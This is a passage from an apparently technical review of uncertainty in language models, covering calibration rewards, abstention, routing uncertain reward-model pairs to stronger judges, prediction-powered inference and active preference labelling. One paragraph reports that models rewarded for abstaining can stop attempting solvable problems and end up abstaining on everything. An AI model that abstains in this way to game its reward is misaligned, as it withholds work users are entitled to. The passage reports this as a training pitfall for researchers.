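$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2$$

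on average, and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2$$

These are exactly the calibration rewards for right and wrong answers. A benchmark with a penalty tests one threshold at a time, while the calibration reward covers all of them and gives more weight to low thresholds.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They also trained it separately on 15,000 mathematics problems and repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. The "new tasks" in the table are question sets unlike the training data.

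| Model and training data | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | With calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | With calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
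| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | Correctness only | 61.7% | 0.38 | 50.8% | 0.48 |
| | With calibration | 61.3% | 0.09 | 49.3% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Correctness only | 62.7% | 0.36 | 65.5% | 0.29 |
| | With calibration | 61.8% | 0.23 | 65.6% | 0.17 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on the training task by at most a point and greatly reduced the calibration error in most cases. Accuracy on new tasks rose in some runs and fell in others. The calibration errors under the ordinary reward are about as large as they could be for an overconfident model. A model with 63% accuracy that always claimed to be certain would have a calibration error of 0.37, which is what Qwen2.5 had.

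A calibrated model's confidence may still not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, a model that always stated its average accuracy would have a Brier score of about 0.24. After calibration training, Qwen2.5 scored 0.21, OLMo-2 scored 0.24 and Qwen3 scored 0.28. Only Qwen2.5 did better than the baseline, so most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from lowering confidence on all questions. On new tasks, all three models beat the equivalent baseline by 0.03 to 0.06, though some of that margin may come from lower confidence on harder kinds of question.

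Training a separate model to predict whether the answers were correct worked almost as well as the calibration reward on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07. On mathematics, the separate model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67). But its calibration error on new tasks was higher, and it requires running a second large model.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether asking the model to write about its uncertainty was enough without the calibration reward. For the model trained only on correctness, this reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of only 0.09 even without that analysis, so the reward mattered much more than the prompt.

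### Where calibration training falls short

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after training with Damani and colleagues' reward, stated confidences cluster around a few values, which right and wrong answers share. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a likely cause: a model that starts out stating only a few high values rarely tries others, so reinforcement learning has few other values to reward. Fine-tuning the model on a wider range of confidences before reinforcement learning improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

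The proof that accuracy and calibration go together applies to the best possible policy, not to the training that leads to it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that in overconfident models, the changes that most improve accuracy tend to worsen calibration. Its method therefore rewards the reasoning for correctness and the stated confidence for calibration, and keeps the two from affecting each other's training.

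It is also unclear how much the stated confidence depends on the written reasoning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that calibration training mainly changes how the model's last layers turn an existing internal signal into a number. After training, the model stated low confidence in most of its wrong answers, but its reasoning changed little. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict correctness from the model's text. The written analysis of uncertainty helped small classifiers, but a 7-billion-parameter classifier did about as well without it, so the analysis seems to spell out information that the solution already contains. *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to tie confidence more closely to the reasoning by also using confidence that the model states as it reasons.

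Rewarding abstention directly is simpler but can stop a model from learning. Suppose abstaining earns 0.5 and a model early in training solves 30% of hard problems. It earns more by abstaining than by trying, so it may stop attempting problems it could have learned to solve. Moon cites work in which models trained this way ended up abstaining on everything. Under the calibration reward, an honest attempt at those problems still earns 0.09 on average, while a deliberate failure earns zero.

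### The demand for answers

One objection is that users want answers. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before replying, and they may prefer an assistant that always answers. A developer whose model abstains also ranks lower on leaderboards that score by accuracy. Kalai and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use and could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be.

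They reply that a stated rule removes the conflict on leaderboards, because a model can guess when the rule favours guessing. The GPT-5-mini result supports this, since the model lost no accuracy once the prompt told it to guess. OpenAI's post about the research, *why language models hallucinate*, adds that better models won't make the problem disappear, because some questions have no available answer.

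A model that states its confidence with each answer doesn't have to choose between answering and abstaining. The stated confidence can also improve accuracy. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. But stating a confidence helps only users who take it into account. Kalai and colleagues think it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer from people who ignore warnings about uncertainty.

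It is less certain how much leaderboards contribute to hallucination. The SimpleQA experiment shows which safeguards a scoring rule would favour, but not how developers respond to the rule. Hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, although accuracy remained the usual headline score. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and scored below the company's older model.

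## Using uncertainty to decide where to spend labels and stronger judges

A reward model can't decline to answer when it is unsure, as a language model can, because every pair of responses needs a score during training. But a developer can send the doubtful pairs to a stronger judge or a person without changing the training objective. Doing so helps only if the uncertainty estimate identifies pairs that the stronger judge or person would score more accurately. It also has to do this better than random selection, which requires no uncertainty estimate.

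### Sending doubtful pairs to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a routing system of this kind for reinforcement learning. It has four steps:

1. A pairwise reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, reads two responses together and predicts the difference between their rewards.
2. The model also estimates its uncertainty $u$, with a formula similar to that of the Bayesian linear head described earlier. The value is close to 1 for familiar pairs and rises for unfamiliar ones.
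3. If $u$ is below a threshold, the system keeps the predicted difference. Otherwise DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, names a winner or a tie. A win counts as a large fixed difference and a tie as zero.
4. Each response's advantage is its average difference from the other responses to the same prompt. Training then proceeds as usual.

Suppose a response's predicted differences from three others are 0.4, −0.2 and 1.5, which average to an advantage of 0.57. The third comparison is uncertain, and the judge prefers the other response. If a win is treated as a 99% probability and converted to log-odds, the 1.5 becomes −4.6 and the advantage falls to −1.47. A single verdict can therefore outweigh the other comparisons, and any doubt the judge had is lost unless it called a tie.

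The system doesn't send a pair to a stronger judge just because the predicted difference between the two responses is small. If the pair resembles the training data, a small difference probably means people find the responses about equally good, and a stronger judge can't change that.

Xu and colleagues compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy on two tests of reward models.

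| Test | Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to the stronger judge achieved 86% of the improvement available from sending them all, while sending the same number at random achieved 36%. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so comparing the methods at equal numbers of calls slightly overstates the benefit of routing by uncertainty. At an equal running time of about 540 seconds, uncertainty routing still scored 90.6%, compared with 89.1% for random routing.

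The differences were smaller once the scores had trained a policy:

| Pairs sent to the judge in training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| 6.6%, by uncertainty | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| 6.4%, at random | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| 18.3%, by uncertainty | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| 17.5%, at random | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

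Uncertainty routing usually did better, but the paper gives no error bars. A win rate near 29% on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts has a standard error of about two percentage points. In one Arena-Hard row, random routing to a better judge scored below no routing, which is more likely noise than a real effect. The evidence that routing finds misjudged pairs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it produces a better policy.

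### Why the kind of uncertainty matters

When the better source is a group of experts, an item can be uncertain because the judge lacks information about their opinions or because the experts disagree with each other. More labels reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two. Lail works for Composo AI, an evaluation company, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, though the paper reports several results unfavorable to its own method.

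The judge predicts what share of experts would choose each label. A statistical model treats that prediction as if it were a certain number of real labels, called the trust, and adds any labels the experts have already given. If the trust is $\lambda$ and there are $n$ real labels, the total evidence is $\lambda + n$. Let $m_j$ be the resulting estimate of the share choosing label $j$. One more label then reduces the expected squared error by

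$$\frac{1 - \sum_j m_j^2}{(\lambda + n + 1)^2}$$

Here are three yes-or-no items with a trust of five:

| Judge's prediction | Expert labels so far | Entropy of the estimate | Value of one more label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | None | 0.69 | 0.0139 |
| 50–50 | Five yes, five no | 0.69 | 0.0020 |
| 90–10 | None | 0.33 | 0.0050 |

Entropy measures total uncertainty and ranks the first two items equally and the third last. But the ten labels on the second item already show that the experts are divided, so an eleventh would add little, and a label for the third item is worth 2.6 times as much.

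Lail first tested the method by having a language model judge 500 imaginary three-sided dice, whose biases were known, from written descriptions. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error and only 0.08 with the true spread of outcomes. The judge's stated confidence was no help, since it averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the bias and 15 when it gave almost all of it.

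The test on real disagreement used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 annotators had decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The experiment revealed between zero and ten of these labels for each pair, then used each rule to select a tenth of the pairs for further labelling.

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
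| Most epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Most total uncertainty (entropy) | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing items to label by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty, which did no better than chance. Choosing the items with the fewest labels worked about as well and needs no model. The fitted trust was nearly the same for every item, at about five labels, so the epistemic ranking mostly followed the label counts. The experiment shows how much is lost by buying labels for items that already have plenty, but it doesn't show that the method can find real items on which a judge's epistemic uncertainty is unusually high. If no item has any labels yet and the trust is uniform, the epistemic and entropy rankings are nearly the same.

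The 83% figure also comes from one of several rules that Lail compared. The planned main comparison used the formula above and was inconclusive. The formula removed 12.7 units of error, and the 95% interval for its advantage over entropy ran from −2.2 to 9.4.

### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Developers often need only an average, such as the share of responses that people would approve. A judge can score thousands of responses, but its average may be biased. A few human labels give an unbiased average with a wide margin of error. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to combine the judge's scores with the human labels that gives a valid confidence interval however bad the judge is.

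Let $J$ be the judge's label and $H$ the human label. The judge labels $n$ items, and both the judge and a person label another $m$, chosen at random. A bar marks an average, so $\bar J_n$ is the judge's average on the $n$ items, and $\bar J_m$ and $\bar H_m$ are the judge's and the human average on the other $m$. The estimate is the judge's average minus its average error:

$$\hat\theta = \bar J_n - (\bar J_m - \bar H_m), \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(J)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(J - H)}{m}$$

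The second term usually dominates because $m$ is small. A constant bias adds nothing to it, so a judge that is always too harsh by the same amount is easy to correct. For example, the errors of Sunkavalli's harshest essay judge varied by about 150 points around their average, so human scores for 100 essays would be enough to estimate that average to within about 30 points.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this estimator with a tuned version, which chooses how much weight $w$ to give the judge:

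$$\hat\theta_w = \bar H_m + w\,(\bar J_n - \bar J_m)$$

With $w = 0$ this ignores the judge, and with $w = 1$ it is the original estimator. The best weight is $\frac{n}{n+m}\,\mathrm{Cov}(H,J)/\mathrm{Var}(J)$.

Suppose a judge passes 62% of 10,000 responses. On another 200 responses, which people also label, the judge passes 62% and people pass 52%. The judge passes 30 that people fail and fails 10 that people pass, so it overestimates the pass rate by (30 − 10)/200, or 10 percentage points.

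| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | Human labels that would give this margin alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 62% | ±1.0 points | interval is in the wrong place |
| 200 human labels only | 52% | ±6.9 points | 200 |
| Original estimator | 52% | ±6.1 points | 256 |
| Tuned estimator (weight 0.61) | 52% | ±5.5 points | 314 |

The judge's 10,000 labels are worth 114 human ones here. If the judge labels enough items, the tuned estimator needs $1 - \rho^2$ times as many human labels as a plain average, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of the human labels, and a correlation of 0.3 saves 9%. The untuned estimator can do worse than human labels alone. On an evenly split question, this happens when the judge is wrong more than a quarter of the time and errs equally often in each direction.

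Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), whom Lail cites, prove that a correction of this kind can at best halve the number of human labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation. This limit matters for testing new models.

Chen and colleagues tested the estimators on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They used three pairs of models and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and revealed only 10% of the human votes, or 41 to 49 per pair. Intervals based on the judge alone were sometimes so biased that they never contained the true win rate. The tuned estimator's 90% intervals contained it about 90% of the time.

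But those intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while the few human votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges were too weak to save any labels. Given the accuracy Chen and colleagues measured, even the best judge could in theory have narrowed the interval by only about 12%. The correction still protected against a badly wrong answer, but using only the human votes would have done the same.

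Other tests found modest savings. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports intervals 85% as wide as those from human labels alone on one set of tasks, compared with 91% to 93% for earlier methods. It puts the saving at 60% of the labels, but interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so the saving is about 28%. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), the method ranked models on three benchmarks with human or reference labels for 5% of the items, and its intervals contained the true values about 89% to 95% of the time.

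The formulas above need a random sample of human labels. If a developer sends people only the items the judge is unsure about, the judge's errors on those items will not represent its errors elsewhere. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) solves this by giving every item a known chance of going to a person, and a higher chance when the judge reports low confidence. Each correction is weighted by the inverse of that chance, so a correction to an item with a 20% chance counts five times. The estimate stays unbiased even if the confidence scores are useless, though they will then save few labels. None of these methods can correct flaws in the human labels, such as those that forced choice creates.

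### Choosing which preference pairs to label

In active learning, the developer applies the same idea to preference data by picking the comparisons the model should learn most from. In an early study, *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024), a reward model trained on an actively chosen 5% of the samples was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%.

Later comparisons with random selection have given less consistent results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the current policy keeps writing new responses for labelling. Reward models and GPT-5 judges supplied the labels. The active selection method chose prompts on which the policy's responses had high entropy, then response pairs with a large gap in the policy's implied reward.

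Active selection gave no consistent advantage in win rate. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness prompts, random selection had the higher win rate for all three policies tested, with 85% against 66% for Qwen3-1.7B. Active selection did help when training was unstable. With a weaker reward model as the judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on standard benchmarks under random selection and nothing under active selection. That average comes from three runs with very different results, so a single collapsed run could account for most of it.

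The entropy of a policy's responses may be a poor guide to which labels are informative. A request for a poem has many possible answers, so entropy can be high even when the model predicts people's preferences well.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) measured ignorance about preferences more directly. The system, built at Google DeepMind, samples 16 responses to each prompt and scores them with an ensemble of 100 small networks. It then requests a label for the pair on which the networks' predicted preferences vary most. If every network gives A a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero and the system chooses another pair. If half give A a 10% chance and half give it 90%, the average is still 50%, but a label would show which half is right.

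With fewer than 20,000 labels, this matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. However, ordinary RLHF collected all its comparisons from the starting policy, while the new method updated the policy and reward model after every batch. An online version that chose pairs at random also did much better than ordinary RLHF, so using uncertainty explains only part of the tenfold reduction in labels. The paper also projects a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but this extrapolates far beyond the data. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both simulated the human choices and scored the final policies.

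The most informative pair of answers for a reward model may be a poor one for training a policy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and compared ways to choose two of the answers for another language model to label. They used each resulting dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

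| How the pair was chosen | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the winner | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One answer from a large Qwen model, one from a small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse policy than random selection. It produced a slightly better reward model, but the gain was less than the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. DeltaUCB did well on both the policy and the reward model. It picks the pair that could have the largest quality gap, given the uncertainty in the estimates. Melikidze and colleagues argue that such pairs give DPO a clearer signal than two answers of similar quality.

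The last row shows that much of the benefit for the policy comes from the gap, not from the uncertainty estimate. Always treating the large model's answer as the winner needs no labels and produced the best policy. But it produced a poor reward model and did badly with two alternatives to DPO. Random selection did much better with those alternatives, though only with large datasets.

### Weighing the computation against the labels saved

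In Oh and colleagues' experiment, each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. Whether the extra time is worth paying for depends on the price of labels. If a GPU costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents. With human comparisons at $1 each, active selection would pay for itself by saving one label every five cycles. With AI labels at a tenth of a cent each, it would have to save about 190 per cycle. In most of their tests it saved no labels, so the extra computation would have been wasted however little it cost.

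Melikidze and colleagues found that 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 random ones. That could save a lot of money when experts do the labeling, but their pipeline has to generate 30 answers for every prompt, which they acknowledge takes a lot of compute.

The time routing takes is more predictable because the reward model produces its uncertainty estimate in the same pass as its score. On RewardBench, Xu and colleagues needed 609 seconds when they sent 42.5% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1, compared with 1,113 seconds when they sent all of them and 107 seconds when they sent none. Other uncertainty estimates may not work as well, since *RewardUQ* found that no method was consistently best. Labelling a few hundred random pairs with the strong judge would show whether the reward model's errors are concentrated among the pairs it marks as uncertain.
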